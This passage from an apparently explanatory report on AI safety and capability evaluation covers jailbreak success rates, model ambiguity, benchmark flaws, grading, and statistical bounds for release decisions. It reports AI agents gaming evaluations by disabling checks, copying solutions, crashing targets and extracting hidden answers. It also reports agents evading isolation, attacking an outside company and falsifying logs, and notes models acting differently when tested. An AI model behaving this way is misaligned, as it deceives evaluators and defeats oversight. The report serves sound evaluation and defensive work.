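| Recommended by Meta | Allows non-ASCII characters | 16-bit | 73% |
| Recommended by Meta | Strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system message | Strict | 16-bit | 47% |

With a system message, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 71% to 85%. Without one it was 47%, so a tester who left it out would have thought the model much safer than it is in its recommended setup. Chance could explain some of the smaller differences but not the drop to 47%, since the 95% interval for 77 successes in 100 attempts is about 68% to 84%. Beyer and colleagues also write that 8-bit precision lowered ASR by 14%, but they compare it with the Hugging Face row, which also has a different template. With the same template, the drop was six points.

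The token filter removes attacks that a user couldn't type. GCG searches over tokens, and some sequences of tokens can't be produced by typing text. An attack that includes a control token, for example, could succeed in a laboratory but be useless in a chat window. Beyer and colleagues found that both nanoGCG and HarmBench often let such attacks through, although in this experiment the stricter filter changed ASR by only one point. This problem also matters less for open-weight models, because anyone who runs one can feed it any tokens they like.

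An invisible token made a larger difference in another experiment. Llama 2 begins every response with a token for a blank space, which the usual software doesn't add automatically. GCG is designed to make the model start with a set phrase such as "Sure, here". If that phrase lacks the blank, part of the optimization is wasted on suppressing the blank. ASR was 91% with the blank and 63% without it. Reading the responses would not have revealed the mistake, because the blank doesn't show in the text.

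Quantisation can matter even more. Evertz and colleagues repeated the secret-key test on copies of open-weight models from two suppliers, Ollama and TheBloke, at different levels of quantisation. Attacks on either supplier's unquantised copy of CodeLlama 7B succeeded 18% to 19% of the time. At 4 bits, they succeeded 15% of the time against Ollama's copy and 58% against TheBloke's. Heavier quantisation did not always make a model less safe. Ollama's Llama 2 7B revealed its key least often at 2 bits, possibly because quantisation had damaged its ability to repeat anything accurately.

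### What should a tester report?

Readers often can't tell which model a study tested. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers from leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. In 53 of them, the description was too vague to identify the exact model, and in nine more this was true of part of the work. None of the papers discussed the problem. Evertz and colleagues call it model ambiguity and recommend reporting:

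- the exact version identifier, the means of access and the date
- for open-weight models, the repository, the commit (the identifier of one revision of the files) and any further training
- the prompt format, quantisation level, decoding settings and any processing of the responses

Developers update open-weight models too. Microsoft released a major update of Phi-3 Mini under the same name, but it published scores for both versions and documented the commit, so testers can still retrieve the earlier one. For a proprietary model, the same details identify the version tested but do not make it available again. Berriche and colleagues therefore also recommend storing the raw responses, which lets others apply a different grader without sending new prompts.

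### Users can change an open-weight model after release

The developer of an open-weight model can't control what people do with it. They can delete the system message, run it without filters, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of their own. Beyer and colleagues count changing the parameters as an attack in their threat model. If V is the set of versions that an attacker can produce, including the original, the attacker can pick the most compliant one, and

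$$\max_{v \in V}\, \mathrm{ASR}(v) \;\ge\; \mathrm{ASR}(\text{published version})$$

A test of the published version therefore gives a minimum for the attacker's success rate but no maximum. A measured rate of 5% doesn't rule out 95% after a little fine-tuning. To support a stronger claim, the developer would have to test fine-tuned versions too, and state how much data and computing power the attacker is assumed to have.

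Users can also weaken a model by accident. Someone who downloads TheBloke's 4-bit copy of CodeLlama to save memory may not know that it leaks secrets three times as often as the unquantised model. Deniz and colleagues studied distillation, in which developers train one model to imitate a stronger one, and found that adversarial robustness fell from 56.9 to 2.6 on the same base architecture. They measured robustness by whether small changes in wording mislead the model on tasks such as sentiment analysis. The result is a reason for caution about further training in general, but it doesn't show that the model stopped refusing harmful requests.

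Customers can fine-tune some proprietary models as well. Evertz and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples for a different experiment. But the provider can inspect the training data and shut down an altered model, whereas nobody can recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

### An audit of ten models

The most detailed comparison of proprietary and open-weight models is the September 2026 audit by Berriche and colleagues. They gave 48,662 questions from eight cybersecurity benchmarks to two proprietary models (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), four general open-weight models and four open-weight models specialised for cybersecurity. The questions test knowledge and analysis, such as rating the severity of a software flaw, so the scores measure correct answers and do not measure refusals. But the harness works much as it does in a safety test, and many of the errors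 arose in the harness.

The researchers first ran each benchmark with its original pipeline, filling in whatever its developers had not specified. The documentation left out or contradicted 44 of the 72 settings they checked. They then ran each benchmark again with standardised prompt formats, decoding, response lengths, answer extraction and scoring, keeping the same questions and answer key. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 would mean the ten models finished in the same order both times.

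| Benchmark | Average score, original | Average score, standardised | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-CS | 68.8% | 83.0% | −0.47 |
| SecEval | 39.3% | 71.4% | 0.03 |
| SECURE | 72.7% | 88.2% | 0.65 |
| CTI-Bench | 45.7% | 47.0% | 0.64 |
| AthenaBench | 48.0% | 58.3% | 0.42 |
| CyberMetric | 59.4% | 92.3% | 0.73 |
| RedSage-Bench | 75.2% | 84.6% | 0.71 |
| SecBench | 59.8% | 81.9% | 0.50 |

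Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. On MMLU-CS, all four specialised models fell three to seven places, so a buyer who trusted the original ranking would have overrated them. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 rose at least three places on every benchmark.

The proprietary models kept their rank more often, in 12 of 16 comparisons, compared with 9 of 64 for the eight open-weight models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still rose five places on one benchmark and fell five on another, while GPT-5.4 never moved more than one place.

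GPT-5.4's published rank change of zero seems to leave out its worst evaluation failure. SecEval limits responses to five tokens, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The harness searched the error messages for the letters A to D, found a few accidental matches and reported a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the score was 81.4%. At 0.3%, GPT-5.4 would have been at or near the bottom of the original ranking and then risen sharply, so the published rank change probably uses the repaired score. In a safety test that only looks for refusal phrases, the same error messages could have counted as 2,189 successful attacks.

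Answer extraction affected the open-weight models far more than the proprietary ones. RedSage-Bench comes with three rules for finding the answer in a response and doesn't specify which one is official. The table shows the results of applying all three to the same stored responses.

| Model | Whole response must match | Start of response must match | Pattern search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
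| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.5% | 91.3% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.1% | 45.6% | 45.7% |
| Primus-Merged 8B | 0.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% |

Primus-Merged often gave the right letter and then went on writing, which the strictest rule counts as wrong. The proprietary models followed the requested format, so the choice of rule hardly affected them. This may be partly because developers wrote some of these benchmarks for hosted services. The released code for CTI-Bench and CyberMetric sends questions to such a service and has no chat template for locally run models.

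How invalid answers were scored had the largest effect. On one CTI-Bench task, Gemma 4 gave only two valid answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The original rule ignores invalid answers and gives a score of 100%, while counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. On an AthenaBench task, nine of the ten models gave some invalid answers, and counting these as wrong lowered the scores by a median of 55.9 points.

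An ASR has the same weakness. Suppose a provider's filter had blocked 100 of the 400 prompts in the worked example, and the judge had flagged 20 of the other 300 responses. The ASR would be 5% with the blocked prompts included and 6.7% without them. The tester should also report the number of blocked prompts, because the 5% figure describes the whole product and the 6.7% figure describes the model behind the filter.

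Judging policy affects scores even when there is an answer key. On a CTI-Bench task about identifying who carried out an attack, Qwen 3.6 scored 32% when only the correct group counted and 62% when related groups also earned credit. Safety testers must similarly decide how to score partial compliance. For the standardised scores, Berriche and colleagues used strict grading with GPT-5.4 as the judge. GPT-5.4 was right on 113 of 120 deliberately difficult cases that two people had labelled. Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded the other nine models' answers and agreed with 99.6% of GPT-5.4's verdicts. Both judges had the correct answers, so we shouldn't expect the same agreement about harm.

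The standardised scores aren't necessarily the true ones. Berriche and colleagues acknowledge that other rules for extraction, invalid responses and partial credit are also defensible. They didn't measure how much scores vary when a model answers the same questions again, and the two proprietary models they tested are too few to represent proprietary models in general.

### Where the evidence is thin

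Outsiders rarely know what either kind of model learned from, because publishing a model's parameters doesn't reveal its training data. A model trained on prompts from a published safety benchmark will look safer on that benchmark than on new requests. Evertz and colleagues looked for signs that models had been trained on PrimeVul, a collection of real software flaws. They gave four proprietary and three open-weight models the first half of each of 100 change descriptions and 100 pieces of code, and no model could complete any of them. This suggests the models hadn't memorized PrimeVul, but it isn't evidence about whether developers have trained on HarmBench.

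It is also unclear whether judges make as many errors on proprietary models' responses as on open-weight models'. Larsen, Kadadekar, and Schwinn and colleagues tested open-weight models, most of them small. In Song and colleagues' data, the GPT judge agreed with people far more often about two proprietary models than about three small open-weight ones, but Llama Guard did not. Applying judges' error rates measured on small models to large proprietary ones would commit what Evertz and colleagues call the surrogate fallacy, which they found in 34 of the 72 papers they reviewed.

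Much of the published evidence about proprietary models comes from their own developers. *EvalSafetyGap* treats a system card as authoritative about how the developer tested its model, but not as independent evidence that one model is safer than another. Outsiders also have little basis for estimating how often unannounced updates change a safety score, or how many tests a suspension has cut short.

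To compare proprietary and open-weight models fairly, a tester would send both the same prompts, with the provider's filters on and then off, and have people label a random sample of each model's responses. The provider would have to cooperate, since only it can switch off the filters and guarantee that it won't suspend the tester's account.

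## Can success be checked without a model's opinion?

Software can check success without a model's opinion when success leaves a trace, such as a repaired program, a copied password or a changed account balance. It can't check in this way whether advice is dangerous or whether an argument would persuade someone. Even where outcome-based grading is possible, it makes mistakes, because people write the checks and the model being tested may find a way around them.

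### Checking what happened

In the secret-key test that Evertz and colleagues ran, the harness only had to search each response for the key to detect success. Cybersecurity testers do something similar with capture-the-flag tasks, where the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. If the flag is long and random, a model will practically never produce it by luck, so false alarms don't build up over thousands of attempts the way they do with a model judge.

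For code, the harness can check success by running tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects, each based on a bug that the project's programmers fixed. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix. The harness applies the model's changes and runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set failed before the fix and should now pass, and the other passed before and should still pass. The model solves the problem only if every test passes.

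When a model uses tools, the harness can compare the system's state before and after the run. For example, if an attacker hides an instruction to forward a customer's file, the tester can check whether the file arrived at the attacker's address.

| Task | What the tester can check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or repairing code | Whether the tests pass | Faults that no test covers |
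| Breaking into a test system | Whether the model submitted the flag | Whether it found the flag by the intended route |
| Protecting a planted secret | Whether the secret appears in the output | A paraphrased or encoded secret |
| Using tools | Whether files, accounts or messages changed | Harm outside the places the harness inspects |
| Giving dangerous advice | Usually nothing, without carrying out the advice | Whether the advice would work |
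| Persuading people | Nothing, without human participants | Whether anyone would change their mind |

Testers still need judges or human labels for the last two rows. A chemist could estimate whether a set of instructions would work, but that estimate is an opinion, and nobody should run the experiment to confirm it. Most prompts in a benchmark like HarmBench ask for this kind of text.

An outcome check also answers only the question its designer wrote into it. Code can pass every functional test and still contain a security hole. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security*, therefore count a task as solved only if a single output meets both requirements:

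$$\text{share solved} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\;\max_{1\le j\le k}\; f_{tj}\,s_{tj}$$

Here n is the number of tasks and k is the number of outputs the model may produce for each. For output j on task t, f_tj is 1 if the output passes the functional tests and 0 if it fails, and s_tj is defined the same way for the security checks. The product is 1 only if the output passes both. Suppose a model gets one attempt per task and writes working code on 80% of tasks and secure code on 80%. Its code could be both working and secure on anywhere from 60% to 80% of tasks, so the two separate scores don't determine the joint one.

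### Ten attempts at a network attack

An exact check removes the judge's errors, but the target model's behaviour still varies from one attempt to the next. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 in 10 for a newer version of the same model.

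The success rate seems to have doubled, but ten attempts are too few to be sure. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. These are exact binomial intervals, which are slightly wider than Wilson intervals and safer for such small samples. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten attempts would still differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of comparisons.

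AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. It allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so the comparison could use more than 8 billion tokens.

Other results do suggest that the newer version was better. It completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI also records how many steps each attempt completes, which is more informative than a pass-or-fail result. The earlier version averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. If AISI had reported only completed attacks, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that never got past the first step.

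A security decision may not need a precise success rate. Three successes are enough to prove that the model can complete the attack. Ten failures would be much weaker evidence that it can't, because a model that succeeds 26% of the time has a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row.

The simulated network also had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for triggering alerts. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but AISI can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

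### Tests that reject correct answers

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500 that seemed fair. It later re-examined 138 of those 500, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had flaws in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

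In 49 of the problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. For one of them, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct repair with a different name failed. In another 26, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description left out. One description covers a single bug, but the tests cover three, because the original programmers had fixed them together. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

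The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which a model had often failed, and impossible problems are more common in such a group. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16.4% of the benchmark, still more than the 5% to 10% estimated by Epoch AI, a research organisation.

If all 82 had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter name that the description didn't spell out, and the model's reasoning included that name from the software's release notes. A model that has seen the answers in training can therefore pass a faulty test that a better programmer would fail.

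OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and the researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

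Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks the filter passed, so the true share could be higher. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of all the tasks, which found 15% to 24% unsolvable. OpenAI's category is broader because it also includes tasks whose tests are too easy to pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and the researcher.

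Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, so at least 56 of those must have been broken. Weak tests probably explain some of these passes, and memory or copying may explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

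In an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, weak tests that accept wrong solutions make a model look more capable than it is, which may delay a release unnecessarily. Tests that reject correct solutions make the model look less capable than it is, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

### Would anyone use the code?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, asked four people who maintain projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 265 AI-written changes that had passed the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes, after an adjustment for the reviewers' inconsistency. Some of the rejected changes had bugs or broke other code, while others only had poor style. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would usually revise the work,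 so METR doesn't present this result as a limit on what the models can do.

METR also checked whether the tests had rejected correct changes. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one problem. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which counted tests that could reject a correct change, whether or not they had, in a group of problems chosen for repeated failure. Because METR's sample covered only 27 problems, the true rate could also be as high as 18%.

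### Passing the test without doing the task

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator implemented it. They distinguish solution contamination, where the model finds the answer, from grader gaming, where it passes the check without doing the task. Their figures come from past evaluations by CAISI, where they work.

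CAISI found that on one set of capture-the-flag challenges, 0.3% of all attempts succeeded because the model searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs. On SWE-bench Verified, 0.2% of attempts passed because the model had disabled some of the checks in the code. On a third benchmark, 4.8% of attempts succeeded by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the specified vulnerability. The software correctly detected that the server was down, but crashing it didn't show the skill CAISI wanted to measure. All three percentages are minimums, because CAISI may have missed some cases.

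AISI later found that all five models it had tested for cheating, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic, attempted it, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning and did not reliably report it when asked, so testers can't depend on a model's own account.

Cheating can make a score meaningless if it is frequent enough. METR (2026) found this in June when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.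 In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, succeeding honestly in four, failing honestly in two and cheating in four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if METR discards those attempts and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so how METR counts cheating can change it substantially.

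Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard method, gives the model no credit for a result it didn't earn, but understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as success assumes that the passing result is all that matters, which would be reasonable only if the shortcut also worked outside the test. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

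METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI, which made the model, supplied those benchmark scores and had to approve the published account. METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to that review, but that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

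A tester can at least publish the number of cheating attempts and the score under each way of counting them. A reader who saw only the 11.3-hour figure could not tell that it depended on a scoring rule.

### Keeping the grader out of reach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents cheated during a cybersecurity evaluation by attacking a company outside the test, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

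Their report suggests that broken tasks are a security problem as well as a measurement problem. Most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had accidentally been given an impossible task. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged information, and about 700 joined the attack.

The agents' reasoning assumed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained by an unintended route. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented that check. The agents still looked for ways to alter the records, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some falsified entries, all on a small scale.

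An evaluator therefore has to protect the records as well as the grader. The grader is safest when it runs on a separate system that the agent can't contact and receives the agent's work only after the agent has stopped. Software outside the agent's control should write the log, because otherwise a reviewer checking it for cheating may be reading a version the agent has edited. The evaluator also has to isolate agents from each other, since an agent that can't reach the grader might learn about it from one that can.

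CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends several further measures:

- preventing agents from editing files used in scoring, as SWE-bench Verified does by typically restoring the tests before it runs them
- adding checks that the agent doesn't know about, such as extra tests with different values
- removing leftover files and version histories that reveal the solution
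- stating the rules clearly in the task and enforcing them

CAISI now runs its coding tests without internet access. Its cybersecurity tests allow software installation and access to a short list of approved websites. An earlier rule was too strict and banned models from looking up any additional information about a vulnerability, although a human researcher would normally download the software's source code and study it. CAISI changed the rule because a model that can't use legitimate methods may appear less capable than it would be in practice.

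Isolation doesn't fix a faulty test. Requiring a working solution for every task before the evaluation starts would remove impossible tasks, and might remove a motive for cheating with them, but it would leave in tests that are too narrow, because the original programmers' solution passes them.

### What do human reviewers add?

A score doesn't show how the model got it, so testers read transcripts, which record the instructions, the model's commentary and its actions. A transcript can show that the model succeeded by cheating, or that it failed because a tool was broken. According to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post about AISI's work, a pass rate also can't show whether a better setup would let the model solve more tasks.

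Reading every transcript is rarely practical. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) reports that manual review was infeasible, so CAISI gave the transcripts to several language models with a rubric. Each model rated its confidence in any cheating it found from 1 to 10, and CAISI used an average of 5 as the cut-off. CAISI staff then confirmed each reported case of successful cheating by hand, which removed false alarms but could not recover cases the models had missed.

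Checking success therefore again requires a model's opinion, although on an easier question than whether a response is harmful. CAISI made the question easier still, and the reviewing models more reliable, by giving them the intended solution. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with AISI and other evaluators on how to build and validate such tools.

A small random sample will usually miss rare cheating. If 0.2% of attempts succeed by cheating, a person who reads 100 random transcripts has only an 18% chance of seeing a case. They would need to read about 1,500 to have a 95% chance. At the 4.8% rate that CAISI found on one benchmark, 100 transcripts would almost certainly include a case.

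Long transcripts make this work far more expensive than labelling chatbot responses. Souly and colleagues paid $1.84 for each human-labelled response. Wijk and her co-investigators, who had about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, used about $400,000 in free computing credits. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although some of it paid for experiments and for analysing the agents' messages. Three people also worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and they still had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

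Human reviewers make mistakes too. In METR's study, the maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people, without being told who had written them. The projects had already accepted all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR allowed for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%. With only 47 changes, the true baseline could be from about 54% to 80%, which would put that model's adjusted rate between 43% and 63%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

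A tester with limited time should usually have people read every successful attempt, because a difficult test produces few successes and each could be a cheat. The tester should also have people read a random sample of failures. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a refusal, a broken task or a crashed tool scores zero, just as a real lack of skill does, but only a lack of skill is evidence that the model is safe to release.

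## What must an evaluation guarantee before a security decision rests on it?

To justify releasing a model, an evaluation has to support a claim about attackers, for example that someone who makes 1,000 attempts has less than a 5% chance of getting a harmful answer from the finished product. A one-attempt ASR can't support that claim, even if it is zero. The developer also needs:

- a stated threat model and attempt budget
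- an upper bound on the failure rate, not only an average
- judge error rates measured on the same kind of responses
- attacks adapted to the system under test
- a fixed and repeatable configuration
- a grader that the target model can't influence
- a decision rule set in advance

### A threat model with numbers in it

Without a threat model, a developer can truthfully report that a model resisted every attack even if no attacker tried more than once. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* shows how specific a threat model can be. It is part of a voluntary code of practice that helps developers of the most advanced general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act. It describes one class of attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. That definition concerns the theft of a model's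 parameters, but a developer could describe a jailbreaker just as precisely, perhaps as a member of the public with one account, a week of free time and 1,000 attempts.

The developer should fix the number of attempts before testing. Otherwise it could measure success at 1, 10 and 100 attempts and publish whichever figure looks best. *EvalSafetyGap* calls for specifying attempt budgets in advance, and its review of 373 studies gave a high attack success rate no extra weight if the budget or the judge was unclear.

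An evaluator can check a threat model by asking two people separately whether particular attacks, such as spreading attempts over 50 accounts, fall within it. If they disagree, the threat model is too vague to test against.

### An upper bound on failure

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If each response fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing n responses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

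$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the judge flags none of 400 responses, the upper bound on the true rate of harmful responses, p, is about 0.75%, provided that the judge catches every harmful response. If it catches only a share Se of them, the bound applies to p × Se instead. With the 17.4% sensitivity that Gao measured for Qwen2.5-7B, the same result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.3% (0.75%/0.174).

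To keep an attacker's chance of any success in 1,000 independent attempts below 5%, the failure rate per attempt has to satisfy

$$1-(1-p)^{1000} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \le 1-0.95^{1/1000} \approx \frac{1}{19{,}500}$$

With this rate, the first formula gives a requirement of about 58,000 responses without a failure, 146 times as many as in the worked example. The table shows how this requirement grows with the attacker's budget and the judge's errors.

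| Attempts the attacker can make | Clean responses needed, perfect judge | Judge catches 80% | Judge catches 17.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 74 | 343 |
| 10 | 580 | 730 | 3,400 |
| 100 | 5,800 | 7,300 | 34,000 |
| 1,000 | 58,000 | 73,000 | 336,000 |

At this scale, even a judge with a specificity of 99.9% would raise about 58 false alarms, so a person has to read every flag and count only confirmed failures. The calculation must then use the combined sensitivity of the judge and the reader, because the reader can also dismiss a real failure.

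Allowing no confirmed failures also blocks many models that are safe enough. A model with half the permitted failure rate would pass only 22% of the time. Allowing two failures in about 123,000 responses would give the same upper bound and let that model pass 39% of the time.

The bound applies to the average over all prompts, which can hide a weak prompt. If one of 400 prompts failed 2% of the time and the other 399 never failed, the average failure rate would be about 1 in 19,500. An attacker who chose the weak prompt would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts. To establish the same bound for each prompt, the developer would need 58,000 clean responses to every one, or about 23 million in all.

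If a model either always or never complies with a given prompt, repeating the same 400 prompts does not lower the 0.75% upper bound on the share of vulnerable prompts.

Readers can check this requirement themselves if the developer publishes the number of responses, the confirmed failures and the judge's sensitivity. Many publications report too little for this check. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

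### Judge errors measured on this model's responses

If the developer takes the judge's sensitivity from an old validation study, the upper bound can be several times too low. Beyer and colleagues recommend that people check about 100 verdicts for every new attack or defence. This check would reveal a judge that raises far too many false alarms, but 100 random responses from a fairly safe model include too few harmful ones to measure sensitivity.

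The developer can get more harmful responses from a version of the same model without safety training. Under the European Commission's code, evaluation teams should have access to the version with the fewest safety measures, where appropriate. People could label 100 harmful responses from that version and mix them, unmarked, with the responses the judge is grading. If the judge catches 95, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 89% to 98%, and a cautious developer would use 89%.

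This method is imperfect because the unrestricted version may comply openly where the released one hedges or pretends to comply, so the calibration set should also include any confirmed failures from the released model.

### Attacks built for the system under test

Testing a model against a fixed set of attacks mainly shows whether it resists those attacks. Beyer and colleagues cite R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. It also held up relatively well against another attack that tries to make the model begin its reply with a set phrase, but it remained vulnerable to PAIR, which rewrites the request instead. Defences that withstood existing attacks have often failed once someone designed an attack specifically for them.

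The attackers in a test therefore need to know how the defence works, including any filters, and need as much time and money as the threat model allows. They should develop their methods on one set of prompts and report results on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the EU, warns that using the same prompts for both is among the most common and consequential mistakes in capability testing. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. With 400 prompts, that leaves 80 to 120 for the final test. If each prompt received one response and none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be between 2.5% and 3.7%. A developer who needs a tighter bound should start with more prompts.

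A failed attack is evidence of security only if the attackers were competent. To check, the developer can give them a second system with a known weakness and the same budget. If they don't find that weakness, their failure to break the real system is weak evidence that it is secure. The developer should also publish when each attack succeeded, because a team that was still finding new attacks when its budget ran out had not exhausted the system's weaknesses.

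### The same system in the test and in the release

Even a good test may cover a different system from the one people use, because engineers may change a filter afterwards or the provider may serve a compressed version of the model. The International Network recommends recording much the same details of the model and its settings as Evertz and colleagues do, and keeping complete logs from both the target model and the judge. It also recommends comparing early results with published scores to detect a model that is running badly.

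Another team should be able to repeat the test from these records and get a result within the stated uncertainty. The developer should also list the changes that would make the result out of date. Under a similar rule in the European Commission's code, developers describe the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their reasons for release.

### A grader out of the target's reach

Even in a simple chat test, the target model writes the text that the judge reads. A response could include a note that its content is fictional or that reviewers have already approved it, and that note might affect the judge's grade. Agents have more ways to interfere with the grading, so their grader should run on a separate system.

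The developer can test a chat judge by adding such notes to responses that people have labelled harmful and counting how many verdicts change. To test an agent harness, the developer can instruct a model to get a passing score without doing the task. If the model succeeds, the developer has to repair the harness before relying on its scores.

### A decision rule written before the results

A developer who sees a 5% ASR before choosing the limit can easily justify a limit of 6%. Repeated testing also makes passing easier. Suppose a model exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer needs only one pass, that chance rises to 23% with five runs of the whole test and 40% with ten. The rule should therefore set both the result that counts as a pass and the number of times the developer may run the test.

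The International Network describes preregistration, in which evaluators write, review and approve their experiments and a draft of the report before getting access to the model. A dated copy held by someone outside the company would let others check whether the rule had changed.

The rule can set different limits for different harms. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) cites aviation, where a system must meet reliability targets before it enters service, and those targets depend on the consequences of failure.

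The rule also needs a limit on unnecessary refusals, because a model that refuses everything would pass all the harm tests. Beyer and colleagues recommend always measuring both harmful responses and refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to stab a balloon to make it pop. The refusal tests take little compute because one response per prompt is enough.

### What sampling can't guarantee

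All the bounds above assume that future requests resemble the tested ones. If a share w of real requests comes from outside the tested distribution, and nothing is known about how the model handles them, the overall failure rate r can be as high as

$$r \le (1-w)\,p + w$$

Even if p is 1 in 19,500, the bound rises to about 1% when 1% of requests are of an untested kind. More sampling can't lower the bound, because the uncertainty comes from prompts the tester never sends. For example, clean results in English may not apply to other languages. Beyer and colleagues cite research showing that safety training doesn't transfer reliably between languages.

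Attackers can choose untested inputs, so for them w may be 1. GCG, for example, searches for strings that no ordinary user would write. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different 20-token strings, so random sampling would practically never find the few that work. The bounds also don't account for attackers who learn from their failures.

The model itself may also behave differently in a test. If it recognises a share a of the test prompts as tests and never fails on those, then

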